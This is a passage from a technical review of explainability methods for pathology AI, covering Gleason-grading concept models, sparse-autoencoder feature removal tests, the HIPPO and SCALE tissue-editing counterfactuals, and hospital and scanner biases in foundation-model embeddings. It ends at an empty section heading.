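Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, applied this idea to the prostate. An international team of 54 pathologists helped create the dataset of 1,015 tissue microarray cores, which are small discs of tissue arranged in a grid on one slide. Three pathologists outlined the tissue shapes in each core, and the researchers grouped these shapes into nine classes, such as cribriform glands and cords. The model, GleasonXAI, predicts a probability for each class at every pixel, then adds up the probabilities of the classes that belong to each Gleason pattern.

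The readers often chose different classes, so Mittmann and colleagues trained GleasonXAI on their votes instead of a single correct answer. If two readers marked a spot as cribriform and one as poorly formed, the target was two-thirds cribriform and one-third poorly formed. GleasonXAI reached a Dice score of 0.713 for the Gleason patterns, compared with 0.691 for a network trained on the patterns directly, so predicting the patterns through the named shapes didn't reduce accuracy.

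GleasonXAI did badly on rare shapes. It consistently ranked glomeruloid glands (a pattern 4 shape), single cells and comedonecrosis second or lower in its predictions. The grade can still be right. If a spot gets 0.40 for solid groups and 0.35 for comedonecrosis, pattern 5 gets 0.75 in total, but a map of the most likely class shows only solid groups. The explanation is then incomplete, which matters because pathologists use comedonecrosis to assess risk. The model also needed further work on whole slides, especially on the precision of its pattern 5 predictions.

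The readers' outlines are also not independent of the grades they are meant to explain. Each reader saw an area already marked with a Gleason pattern and had to explain that pattern, although readers were encouraged to choose shapes from another pattern if they disagreed. The labels for cribriform glands therefore come mostly from tissue already graded as pattern 4.

### Editing concepts in lung nodules

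A radiology study shows how poor concept predictions affect a bottleneck. In *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026) predicted whether a lung nodule was malignant from its measured size and eight attributes that radiologists use, such as spiculation (a spiky edge) and lobulation (a lumpy outline). Linear regressions trained on 2,610 rated nodules predicted the attribute scores from the embeddings of two CT foundation models, CT-FM and FMCIB.

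Each concept's effect was tested by raising its score from the 10th percentile to the 90th while holding the others fixed. Lobulation had the largest effect, raising the average predicted risk by 4 percentage points with CT-FM and 7 with FMCIB. Subtlety (how well the nodule stands out from the lung) added 2 and 5 points respectively, and spiculation added 3 with both. Sphericity, margin and calcification hardly changed the risk.

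In cross-validation, the predicted calcification score explained almost none of the variation in radiologists' ratings, so the edit changed a number that had little to do with calcification. The result therefore does not show that calcification is irrelevant to cancer or to the model's embeddings. For spiculation, the score explained 17% of the variation with FMCIB and 8% with CT-FM. Testing on the training nodules would have hidden the problem, because FMCIB's scores appeared to explain 98% of the variation there.

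The concepts also added no accuracy. On 2,487 nodules from another hospital, the two bottleneck models had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.73, compared with 0.73 for nodule size alone. The edits are easy to follow, but they change only a small part of a prediction that depends mostly on size.

### When the list lacks a needed concept

The eight radiologist attributes don't include size, so if the study had used only those eight, the model would have lacked its most useful input. In any bottleneck, if the list omits a needed concept, the model either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in a concept with a different name, as in the leakage described earlier.

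In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) describe how a missing concept can also distort the relationship between known ones. They imagine a traveler who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveler expects that moving toward one pole means moving away from the other. But descending below the surface brings the traveler closer to both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

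One way to address this weakness is to add a side channel, a second path from the image to the label that bypasses the concepts. This recovers accuracy, but editing a concept no longer controls the whole prediction. Koh and colleagues point out that it also prevents a clean intervention on a single concept, because the same information can still reach the label through the side channel.

The other reply is to improve the list, which requires a way to tell that it is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues compare the bottleneck's concepts with the features of a sparse autoencoder and look for contradictions like the traveler's. They weight the comparison by how strongly each direction affects the prediction. In 50 simulations, this measure distinguished a round Earth from a flat one, while ordinary geometric similarity didn't. However, the measure can't find a contradiction if the classifier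 is linear in the slide embedding, which is a common last step in pathology. Only one direction then affects the prediction, and every concept points either with it or against it.

### Naming 69 features and keeping the rest

Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, allow the side channel and measure how much of the prediction goes through the named concepts. They divide prostate tissue into squares 32 micrometers wide, a quarter the width of a normal tile, and take each square's embedding from UNI2-h, a pathology foundation model. A sparse autoencoder trained on 4,048 biopsy slides from PANDA turns each embedding into 2,048 features, about 48 of which are active at a time.

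The features get their names from the GleasonXAI outlines. For each of the nine shapes, a small linear model predicts what share of the three readers marked the square. Training can open or close a gate on each feature, and a penalty on open gates keeps the number of features per shape small. The autoencoder continues to train at the same time, so its features shift toward the readers' categories. The labels therefore help create the features, whereas pathologists in the earlier studies named features that already existed.

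Three shapes were too rare to model reliably, which left six. The sets of named features contain 24 for cribriform glands, 17 for poorly formed and fused glands, 16 for well-formed glands, 15 for cords, 12 for solid groups and 5 for comedonecrosis. Many features belong to more than one set, so only 69 distinct features have names. The grading network uses all 2,048 features, including the 1,979 without names. A separate map for each shape is the scaled sum of its named features and requires no further training.

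On biopsy images from a hospital not used in training, the cribriform map separated images with cribriform glands from those without with an AUC of 0.849. Restricting the test to pattern 4 images, where the alternatives look more alike, lowered the AUC to 0.789. A dense network trained on the same outlines reached 0.822 and 0.746 on the same two tests. The test images come from only 21 patients, and the 95% interval around 0.849 runs from 0.723 to 0.984, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

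Zafeiriou and colleagues combined the maps for cords, solid groups and comedonecrosis into one map for pattern 5. On 101 new cores, the combined map had AUCs of 0.846 to 0.919 against outlines drawn by six pathologists.

The grading network's pattern 5 probability did worse on the same cores, at 0.670 to 0.896. On another 143 cores, the gap was much larger. The map, which came from an alignment trained without those cores, scored 0.915 to 0.980, while the network scored 0.599 to 0.689. The network had trained only on needle biopsies, which may explain part of the gap. The map can show evidence of pattern 5 even when the network doesn't predict it, so a pathologist can't assume that a grade is based on the convincing map shown next to it.

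### Agreement on three scanners, and across training runs

Zafeiriou and colleagues tested whole biopsies using 339 slides from 185 patients. Each slide had scans from three instruments and grades from up to three pathologists. The table gives agreement on the Grade Group as weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Scanner | Pathologist 1 | Pathologist 2 | Pathologist 3 | The network's grades from Leica scans |
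|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | 0.804 | 0.746 | 0.795 | – |
| Grundium | 0.812 | 0.795 | 0.734 | 0.872 |
| Hamamatsu | 0.660 | 0.634 | 0.729 | 0.741 |

The pathologists agreed with each other at 0.751 to 0.836, and the network came close to that level on Leica and Grundium scans. On Hamamatsu scans, its agreement with the two pathologists who graded nearly every slide was clearly lower. The named features' share of total activation in tumor also fell, from 38% on the other two scanners to 31%. A comparison network that used the UNI2-h embeddings directly also lost accuracy on Hamamatsu scans, so Zafeiriou and colleagues suspect the problem arises before the autoencoder.

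Separate training runs can produce different dictionaries, so the study repeated the alignment. Four runs started from the same autoencoder, and three started from newly trained ones. Over the seven runs, the AUC of five maps varied by less than 0.01, while the AUC for comedonecrosis, which has five features, ranged from 0.719 to 0.860. This is good evidence that the method reliably recovers the five common shapes. The removal test used only one alignment, so the study doesn't show that the grading network would depend on these shapes equally in every run.

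### Removing the named features

For the removal test, Zafeiriou and colleagues set all of a pattern's named features to zero across a slide, reran the grading network, and counted how many squares it still assigned to that pattern. The network had trained on the autoencoder's features instead of the original embeddings, so zeroing a feature avoids the earlier problem of also discarding the residual.

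As a control, they drew 20 random sets of unnamed features for each pattern, each with as many features as the named set and active about as often. They compared the effects of removing the named and random sets on 100 test slides, and also removed the named sets on all 506.

| Pattern | Named features | Change in its predictions, 506 slides | Change, 100 slides | Range for 20 random sets, 100 slides |
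|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

Removing the well-formed glands, which make up the whole pattern 3 set, also raised pattern 4 predictions by 52% and pattern 5 predictions by 19%. The network apparently treats tumor without signs of well-formed glands as a higher grade, as a pathologist would. But this suggests that the network could overgrade a patient if a poor scan weakened the signal for well-formed glands. Zafeiriou and colleagues don't report what replaced the lost predictions for patterns 4 and 5, or how many Grade Groups would change.

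Removing both sets of named features for pattern 4 left about half of the pattern 4 predictions unchanged. Glomeruloid glands, one of the three rare shapes, have no set of their own, and some of the evidence for the common shapes may also lie in unnamed features. A bottleneck limited to the named features would have lost any information the network gets from the others.

### What the random sets rule out

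The control fixes a clear problem with the PICASSO experiment, where the random features may have been mostly inactive. Here, the random features were active about as often as the named ones, but removing them changed the predictions far less. Neither the number of features removed nor a general tendency of the network to fail when it loses active features can explain this result. For pattern 3, the increase in pattern 4 and 5 predictions is further evidence against general damage, which would be more likely to reduce all tumor predictions.

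With 20 random sets, the named set would rank first by luck 1 time in 21, or about 5% of the time, for each pattern. The size of the gap is stronger evidence than the ranking. For pattern 5, the named set removed 88% of predictions, while the most damaging random set removed 15%.

But the control still doesn't match the features' location or, as with PICASSO, their strength. The named features accounted for 42% of the activation in tumor on the test slides and only 12% in other tissue. A random feature could be active as often as a cribriform feature, but in the connective tissue between glands, where removing it would leave most pattern 4 predictions unchanged. A stricter control would match how strongly the features are active within tumor.

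Random sets are also a poor way to find an important group among the 1,979 unnamed features. Suppose 34 of them together carry as much pattern 4 evidence as the 34 named ones. A random draw of 34 would contain 0.6 of the important ones on average, so all 20 sets could have little effect when removed. A better test would be to rank the unnamed features by attribution and remove the top 34. If this eliminated as many pattern 4 predictions as removing the named set did, the named features would be only half of the explanation.

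The results for single shapes are hard to interpret because their feature sets overlap. Removing the five comedonecrosis features eliminated 65% of pattern 5 predictions. This doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies heavily on dead tissue, because most of those features are also in the cord set, and only one of the five responds to comedonecrosis more than to any other shape. Removing the cord set eliminated 69% and removing the solid-group set eliminated 81%, so the three effects add up to 215%. Removing only the features that belong to a single set would help to separate them. For pattern 4, removing the cribriform set alone eliminated 32% of predictions, and removing the poorly formed set alone eliminated 33%. These two sets are easier to tell apart because they share only seven of their 34 features.

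Comparing the named features with random sets can't show whether the names are right. Alignment selected the named features because they predict the outlines that readers drew inside areas already marked with a grade. If pattern 4 areas also tend to have darker nuclei, a feature for dark nuclei could end up in the cribriform set. Removing it would then lower the pattern 4 predictions even though it doesn't represent the sieve-like shape. A better comparison would use features chosen only for predicting the pattern 4 label, without the outlines. If removing those had the same effect, the test would show that the network depends on signs of pattern 4, but not on cribriform glands in particular.

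## SCALE and HIPPO: changing the tissue to change the prediction

The Gleason test showed that grades depend on certain features, but it removed those features from an embedding, which left no image where a pathologist could confirm that the glands were gone. Other methods change the tissue itself and rerun the model.

HIPPO, the simplest of these methods, comes from the group that later developed PICASSO. In *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024) remove real tiles from a slide or add real tiles from another one. Attention pooling accepts any number of tiles in any order, so the altered set is a valid input and HIPPO doesn't need to generate images of new tissue.

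### Removing and inserting real tiles

Removing tiles also changes the weight of the tiles that stay. If $R$ is the set of removed tiles, the slide embedding $s$ becomes

$$s'=\frac{s-\sum_{k\in R}a_k h_k}{1-\sum_{k\in R}a_k}$$

because the attention weights must still sum to 1. If the tumor tiles held 90% of the attention, removing them makes every other weight ten times larger. A positive prediction after the removal therefore shows that the remaining tissue can produce that prediction by itself. It doesn't show that this tissue contributed much while the tumor was still there.

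Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested HIPPO on Camelyon16, whose test set has 80 lymph node slides without metastases and 49 with them. Pathologists had outlined the tumor in the positive slides. For each of six encoders, the researchers trained five attention models and kept the best one. In three experiments, they removed every tile that touched an outline, inserted each positive slide's tumor tiles into each of the 80 normal slides (3,920 combinations), and inserted a single tumor tile, 128 micrometers wide, into each normal slide. Balanced accuracy in the table averages the share of positive slides and the share of negative slides that a model classifies correctly.

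| Encoder | Balanced accuracy, original slides | Share called negative after tumor removal | Share called positive after tumor insertion | Normal slides where the model missed the single tumor tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 33 of 80 |
| Virchow2 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 24 of 80 |
| Phikon | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0 of 80 |
| REMEDIS | 0.95 | – | 0.86 | 0 of 80 |
| CTransPath | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 28 of 80 |
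| RetCCL | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0 of 80 |

After all the outlined tumor was removed from the 49 positive slides, the UNI model still called about 13 of them positive. Nine of these had contained macrometastases, the larger deposits. A general tendency to call slides positive can't explain this, since the model had classified every original slide correctly, including all 80 normal ones.

Removing a wider margin around the tumor reduced the errors. With a margin of 1,024 micrometers, the model still called about six slides positive. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues suggest that the model may respond to changes that a metastasis causes in nearby tissue, or that it has learned a less robust boundary between positive and negative. Tumor cells just outside the pathologists' outlines would also produce such errors.

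They also tested the surrounding tissue by pasting rings of it into normal slides. Rings 1,024 micrometers wide, starting at the edge of the tumor, produced a positive prediction on average for 10 of the 49 source slides with UNI and 5 with Phikon. But a pasted ring also carries the stain of its original slide. Pasting tissue from the same slides but far from any tumor would control for this, and the main results don't include that comparison.

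### Tumors that the models missed

Missing a metastasis is the more dangerous error, and a small one may be easy to miss because all the tiles in a slide share the attention. Suppose a normal slide has 8,000 tiles with equal attention scores, and an inserted tumor tile scores 5 higher. The tumor tile gets $e^5\approx148$ times the weight of any other tile, but that is only 1.8% of the total. To get half of the attention, its score would have to be about 9 higher.

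The last column of the table is less useful for comparing the encoders, because all 80 tests used the same tumor tile. RetCCL's model detected that tile in every test but detected only 63% of the inserted metastases, the lowest rate of the six models. For most models, sensitivity leveled off once the inserted tumor reached 16 tiles, or about 0.26 square millimeters.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues then searched for the largest tumor area that a model would miss, by repeatedly adding whichever tumor tile had the least effect. In some cases, they could add 1.5 square millimeters of tumor without getting a positive prediction. As a single round patch, that would be about 1.4 millimeters across. The search looks for the worst case, so it doesn't measure how often the model would miss a real tumor of this size.

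In one of the misses, the CTransPath model classified a positive slide as negative, with its attention mostly on fat. Removing the fat restored the correct prediction. Adding the same fat to the other 48 positive slides turned five correct predictions into misses for RetCCL, and one or two for each of the other four encoders reported.

### Choosing the tiles to change

In most of these experiments, pathologists' outlines determined which tiles to change, so the choice didn't depend on the model under test. HIPPO can also search for tiles by their effect on the prediction. In brain tumors, removing the 20% of tiles selected by the search corrected 76% of the slides in which a model had missed an IDH gene mutation, while removing the 20% with the highest attention corrected 16%. The search had picked tiles whose removal raised the predicted probability of a mutation, so it was bound to do well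 on this test, and the 76% isn't independent confirmation. The search is still a good way to find the tissue behind an error.

The researchers planted a shortcut by adding a blue square, imitating a pathologist's marker, to every negative Camelyon16 slide. They then trained a new model, which reached a balanced accuracy of 1.00. Its attention maps highlighted tumor, but removing the tumor left the predictions unchanged, so the maps were misleading.

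On positive slides, the search found only small effects spread evenly over the tissue. This correctly suggested that no particular region was responsible, but the search couldn't have found the blue square, because positive slides don't have one. Removal alone is a poor way to find a shortcut that depends on something being absent. A more direct test would be to insert a blue tile into a positive slide.

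Whole tiles also contain more than the concept a researcher wants to test. In one experiment, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues took tiles with tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes from low-risk breast cancer slides and added them to 253 high-risk slides, and the average predicted risk fell from 0.37 to 0.20. The model had already scored the source slides as low-risk, so other features of those tiles might also have lowered the prediction. Adding tiles without lymphocytes from the same slides would have helped to show how much of the drop came from the lymphocytes.

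A related experiment simulated lymphocyte therapy for melanoma patients by copying their own lymphocyte tiles up to 100 times, rather than adding tissue from other patients. Predicted risk fell by 21% with 100 copies. However, the survival model had a concordance index of only 0.557, barely better than guessing, so its response to extra lymphocytes is very weak evidence of which patients would benefit.

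### Generating tissue for a single tile

Changing one pattern inside a tile while keeping the rest requires generating new pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns that generated tissue can contain artifacts or break biological constraints, such as the normal shape of a nucleus.

In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) generate altered tiles with a method called MoPaDi. It trains an encoder and a diffusion model together, so that the diffusion model can rebuild a tile from the encoder's 512-number embedding. To edit a tile, MoPaDi takes the gradient of the classifier's score for another class, such as microsatellite instability, and moves the embedding in that direction. It also converts the original tile into noise and generates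 the new tile from that noise, which helps preserve details unrelated to the edit.

Pathologists then compare the two images and describe the change that moved the classifier. The edit follows the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest, so a flipped prediction mostly confirms that the edit worked as designed. Žigutytė and colleagues therefore checked the trends with independent classifiers and separated changes in staining from changes in tissue structure. They found that structure accounted for most of the shift in predictions of microsatellite instability. They also stress that such an edit shows what the classifier responds to and doesn't imply a biological cause.

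### How SCALE edits a slide

Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (*SCALE*, 2026) extend generated edits from single tiles to whole slides, and choose the concept before making the edit. They trained a sparse autoencoder on UNI2-h embeddings of 141 million TCGA tiles. It expands each 1,536-number embedding into 12,288 features.

For a given task, SCALE averages each feature over the tiles of every training slide, weighting the tiles by the attention of the model it explains. It then picks the feature whose average is most elevated in the target class compared with the source class. For head and neck tumors without HPV, for example, the tiles where the selected feature is strongest show keratinization.

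SCALE doesn't simply raise that feature. It takes the ten tiles on which the feature is most active and averages all 12,288 of their activations. This average is the prototype, $p$. SCALE then selects the tiles with the highest attention on the slide and moves each tile's activations $z$ most of the way to the prototype:

$$z'=0.1\,z+0.9\,p$$

The decoder $D$ turns $z'$ back into an embedding, and SCALE mixes a tenth of the result with the tile's original embedding $x$. Since the decoder is linear apart from a constant, the two steps combine into

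$$x'=0.9\,x+0.1\,D(z')=0.9\,x+0.01\,D(z)+0.09\,D(p)$$

With the default settings, the new embedding is only 9% prototype. Even so, the images change a lot, with regular colon crypts turning into crowded, irregular glands. Qin and colleagues don't explain how such a small share has such a large effect. Comparing $x'$ with the embedding of the finished image would show whether the generator exaggerates the change.

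PixCell, a diffusion model, generates the tissue images from four-by-four grids of tile embeddings. SCALE fully replaces only the central two-by-two tiles and, around them, blends 10% of the new image with 90% of the existing one. It then moves to the next, overlapping window, which already includes the previous edits. This avoids most of the seams that appear when each window starts from the original slide. With 48 edited tiles, the extra color jump at window borders was 3.7 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 18.9 when the windows were generated independently.

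Finally, UNI2-h encodes the edited tiles again, and the original slide model makes a new prediction.

### How much tissue had to change

Qin and colleagues tested nine edits on 134 slides from 101 TCGA cases, or about 15 slides per edit. They gradually increased the share of tissue tiles they edited. The table gives approximate values for seven of the nine edits.

| Edit | Tissue tiles edited | Predicted probability of the target class |
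|---|---|---|
| Prostate, Gleason pattern 4 to 5 | 1% | above 0.9 |
| Colon, normal to tumor | 6% | near 1.0 |
| Kidney, normal to tumor | 25% | near 1.0 |
| Breast, normal to tumor | 25% | 0.9 |
| Lung, normal to tumor | 25% | 0.9 |
| Head and neck, HPV-positive to HPV-negative | 50% | near 1.0 |
| Head and neck, HPV-negative to HPV-positive | 100% | 0.7 |

The other two edits, from Gleason patterns 1–3 to pattern 4 or 5, raised the probability more gradually.

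The percentages aren't directly comparable between tasks. SCALE edits the tiles with the highest attention first, and if 6% of the tiles hold most of the attention on a colon slide, editing them replaces most of the slide embedding. If a model's attention were spread more evenly, far more tiles would need editing to get the same effect. Reporting the share of attention edited would make the results easier to compare. It's also unsurprising that a tumor detector's prediction changes when a generator adds tumor to the tiles with the highest attention.

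The weakest result is more informative. Even after SCALE had edited every tissue tile, the average predicted probability of HPV reached only about 0.7. One explanation is that the selected concept, a pattern of small dark cells called basaloid morphology, covers only some of what the model associates with HPV. The HPV model that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues studied, for instance, relied on different tissue in different groups of slides. PixCell may also draw basaloid tissue badly. An average of 0.7 could mean that the predictions for all slides moved part of the way, or that most flipped completely and some hardly changed.

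To test whether the location of the edits mattered, Qin and colleagues also edited the same number of randomly chosen tiles. Attention-guided edits produced shifts at least as large as the random edits did in all nine directions, and their advantage was biggest where tissue suited to the edit was sparse. The text gives no numbers for this comparison.

The pooling formula nearly guarantees this result. A tile's influence on the slide embedding is proportional to its attention, so editing a tile with a weight of 0.01 moves the slide embedding twenty times as far as the same edit to a tile with a weight of 0.0005, unless the edit also changes the tile's attention. The comparison also holds the concept fixed, so it can't show whether the concept matters. To test that, SCALE would need to edit the same tiles toward the prototype of an unrelated concept, moving their embeddings the same distance.

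### One feature or a whole prototype

Qin and colleagues also tried raising only the selected feature. They report that this often produced visible artifacts or unintended changes, but they don't give a frequency.

Correlations between features are a likely reason. *Explainable Pathomics Feature Visualization via Correlation-aware Conditional Feature Editing* (2026) describes how changing one measured tissue feature, such as the shape of nuclei, while holding the others constant can produce a combination that doesn't occur in real tissue.

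For example, suppose two features each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A researcher raises the first to 3 and leaves the second at 0. Among real tiles where the first feature is 3, the second averages 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a value of 0 is more than six standard deviations below that average. Although each value looks moderate separately, the generator's training data would contain almost nothing like the combination, so its output is unpredictable.

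This is a concern for PICASSO's generated images too, since they come from raising a single feature. But PICASSO uses a different encoder, autoencoder and image generator, so the failures in SCALE don't show that PICASSO's images are wrong.

Moving toward a prototype avoids the problem by changing all the correlated features together, but the result no longer concerns a single concept. Suppose the ten tiles for keratinization average 8 on the keratin feature and 4 on a feature for strong pink staining, while the original tile has 0 and 1. The steering step raises keratin to 7.2 and pink staining to 3.7. A classifier that used only the pink staining would change its prediction, yet a pathologist looking at the new image would see keratin and find the change reasonable.

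With only ten tiles, a single hospital or an unusual tumor could also strongly influence the prototype. So a SCALE result can support the claim that a model responds to tissue like these tiles, but not that it responds to keratin.

A researcher could resolve some of this ambiguity by repeating each edit with the named feature held at its original value while all the others move to the prototype. If the prediction changed just as much, the named concept would not be needed for the effect. If the autoencoder has split keratin over several features, the researcher would have to hold all of them at their original values, and the image is likely to become less realistic as more features are held.

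### What six pathologists compared

Six pathologists reviewed images from 30 cases without knowing which method had produced them. Two of them assessed each case, for 60 assessments in total. The review covered HPV status, prostate growth patterns and colon tumors, but not the breast, kidney or lung edits.

In the first task, the pathologists rated how plausible the tissue looked. SCALE got a higher rating than both alternatives in 55 of the 60 assessments (91.7%). Neither alternative won any, so the other five must have been ties for the top rating.

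The alternatives were single-feature steering, which often produces artifacts, and independent windows, which leave seams. Since both have visible defects, the 91.7% is evidence that SCALE's images are better than these, but not that they could pass for real tissue. Mixing in real tiles and asking the pathologists to pick out the generated ones would test that. Žigutytė and colleagues ran a blinded study of this kind for MoPaDi.

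In the second task, the pathologists chose whether the edited image or the original looked more like the target class. They chose the edited image in 58 of 60 assessments (96.7%). This is good evidence that SCALE draws the intended pattern, at least in these three tasks. But the original came from the opposite class, so an edited image with even a crude version of the pattern might have been chosen. The question also didn't cover what else had changed.

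The sample is also small. Treating all 60 assessments as independent gives a 95% interval of about 82% to 96% around the 91.7%, but each case appears twice, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Checking an edit with the model that guided it

SCALE relies on the model under test at nearly every step. It uses the model's attention to help select the concept and then to select the tiles. It steers the tiles' UNI2-h embeddings, PixCell generates an image to match them, and UNI2-h encodes that image. SCALE then uses the same slide model to test whether the edit worked. The edit is very likely to raise the probability of the target class, because it is chosen for its association with that class, placed where the model gives the most weight, and generated to match an embedding from the model's own encoder.

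Some of this circularity is unavoidable, because researchers have to run a particular model to find out how it responds. It is a problem when the changed prediction also serves as evidence that the image shows the intended tissue. An image can contain faint textures that a person doesn't notice but that UNI2-h converts into the requested embedding. The prediction would then change for a reason unrelated to the visible glands. The pathologists' review makes it unlikely that the intended pattern is missing from the image, but it can't rule out that something else in the image changed the prediction.

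Qin and colleagues report no check with an independent encoder. They could, for example, encode the edited slides with Virchow2 and classify them with a separate model trained on the same labels. If its predictions also changed, the edit's effect would be unlikely to depend on a quirk of UNI2-h. If they didn't, the edit might still explain the original model correctly, but the explanation might involve something pathologists can't see. Agreement between the models wouldn't rule out a shortcut, because two models trained on TCGA can learn the same one.

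*CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) avoids much of the circularity by starting from a change to the tissue instead of a target prediction. Its generator takes a map of where five types of cell should be, plus 16 numbers for the shape of the nuclei and the color of the stain. A researcher might request larger nuclei with everything else unchanged. The generator makes eight candidate images for each request, and a cell detector picks the one that best matches the requested map, without using the model under test. Two other programs, HoVer-Net and StarDist, then measure whether the requested change appears in the image.

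The generated images still differ measurably from real tissue. The Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike, was 36.7 between generated and real tiles and 16.4 between two sets of real tiles. But Singhal and Rai compare two images generated from the same starting noise, one with the change and one without, so artifacts that both share are less likely to affect the comparison.

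SCALE compares generated tissue with the original scan, so such artifacts could affect the comparison. The natural control would be to redraw the selected tiles from their original embeddings, without steering. Qin and colleagues may have done this for one kidney region. Its tumor probability without steering was 0.021 in one experiment and 0.013 in another, but an untouched region should have given the same number both times. If one of these values comes from redrawn tissue, PixCell alone barely changed the prediction there, which would be worth confirming on all 134 slides.

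## Finding and removing scanner signals and tissue artifacts

TCGA, the archive behind SCOPE, PICASSO and SCALE, collected its slides from many hospitals, which use different stains and scanners. Some freeze the tissue, while others fix it in formalin. Example images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) show that in the lymph node collection *Camelyon*, tiles from Utrecht are markedly more purple than tiles from Nijmegen. If one hospital also contributes more tumors of a certain kind, a model can use the color as a shortcut to predict the tumor type.

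### Hospital signatures in a public archive

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to recognize which hospital had submitted a TCGA slide. Across six cancer types, the AUC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear-cell kidney cancer. After stain normalization, which shifts the colors of all slides toward a common reference, the average AUC stayed above 0.850 for every cancer type and normalization method.

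Patients also differ between hospitals, so some of this signal could be biological. To estimate how much, Howard and colleagues predicted the hospital from clinical records alone and got an average AUC of only 0.623. Clinical records don't capture every biological difference, but the gap suggests that most of the signal comes from how hospitals prepare and scan tissue. They also added an artificial stain artifact to 23 of 69 slides from a single hospital. A network identified the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00, which even grayscale normalization lowered only to 0.934.

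A network can pick up an institution's signature without being trained on tissue images. *Biased data, biased AI* covers 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on non-medical images identified the institution with 70% accuracy, compared with more than 86% for features from a network trained to classify TCGA cancers.

These signatures make models look more accurate than they are. Researchers usually split slides at random, so the same hospital can supply both training and test slides. Howard and colleagues compared this with a split that keeps all of a hospital's slides together. Across 58 clinical, genetic and demographic variables, the stricter split lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average and by as much as 0.291. Of the 56 variables that models could predict with the usual split, 20 were no longer significantly predictable. The PICASSO predictor of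 EGFR mutations also used TCGA slides, which Kim and colleagues describe splitting by patient, without mentioning hospitals. Hospital signatures could therefore have influenced which features it learned to use.

### How strongly current encoders represent the hospital

Foundation models train on far more varied slides, which might teach them to ignore such differences. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested this on ten models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, using 2,000 TCGA tiles from five cancer types and five medical centers. A logistic regression on the embeddings identified the center with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. Each slide supplied ten tiles, and the paper doesn't mention keeping them in the same cross-validation fold, so both tasks may have been easier than they would be on new slides.

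To summarize how an encoder arranges tiles, de Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index. For each tile, they find the $k=50$ tiles with the most similar embeddings. They count how many of these neighbors share the tile's cancer type and how many share its center, and divide one total by the other:

$$R_k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(y_{ij}=y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(c_{ij}=c_i)}$$

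Here $y_i$ and $c_i$ are the cancer type and center of tile $i$, $y_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ are those of its $j$-th nearest neighbor, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the equation in parentheses holds and 0 otherwise. If tiles have on average 30 neighbors of the same cancer type and 40 from the same center, the index is 0.75. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. UNI2-h and the first Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) reports that, in such evaluations, center and scanner are more prominent in the features than biology, which fits all of these models except Virchow2.

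The index isn't enough on its own to judge an encoder's quality. In this dataset, two tiles picked at random share a cancer type 21% of the time and a center 21% of the time, so an encoder that output random numbers would score 1 and rank above every model except Virchow2.

An encoder can also represent the medical center without a classifier using it. To see whether centers caused errors, de Jong and colleagues used a classifier that assigns each tile the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbors. For misclassified tiles, they checked which centers the misleading neighbors came from. With five centers, a fifth of these neighbors should share the tile's center by chance, but for Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

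A nearest-neighbor classifier has to use the whole embedding, while a trained linear classifier can give little weight to features that identify the medical center. Even so, De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression also tended to fail on the tiles where center features had caused the nearest-neighbor classifier's errors. Some of this overlap may occur because certain tiles are hard for any classifier. For example, a tile with little recognizable tissue may resemble others mainly in color.

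*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 20 models and 34 medical centers. Its benchmark, PathoROB, is now commonly used. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, the medical center could be predicted from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labeled a malignant tile normal because it associated the tile's hospital with healthy tissue.

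*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which cites the study before its journal publication, gives robustness scores of 0.463 to 0.877. These appear to be on a scale where 1 means full robustness, so they aren't comparable with the 1.2 for Virchow2. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). Combining stain normalization with embedding correction didn't eliminate the performance drop between centers. The company Aignostics helped create the benchmark and also develops the Atlas 2 models, so the claim in *Atlas 2* (2026) that they are the most robust deserves an independent check.

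*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports more favorable results from controlled experiments on soft tissue tumors, where models showed encouraging robustness to changes of stain and scanner, especially UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN. The models did particularly well when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

### Switching off a planted shortcut

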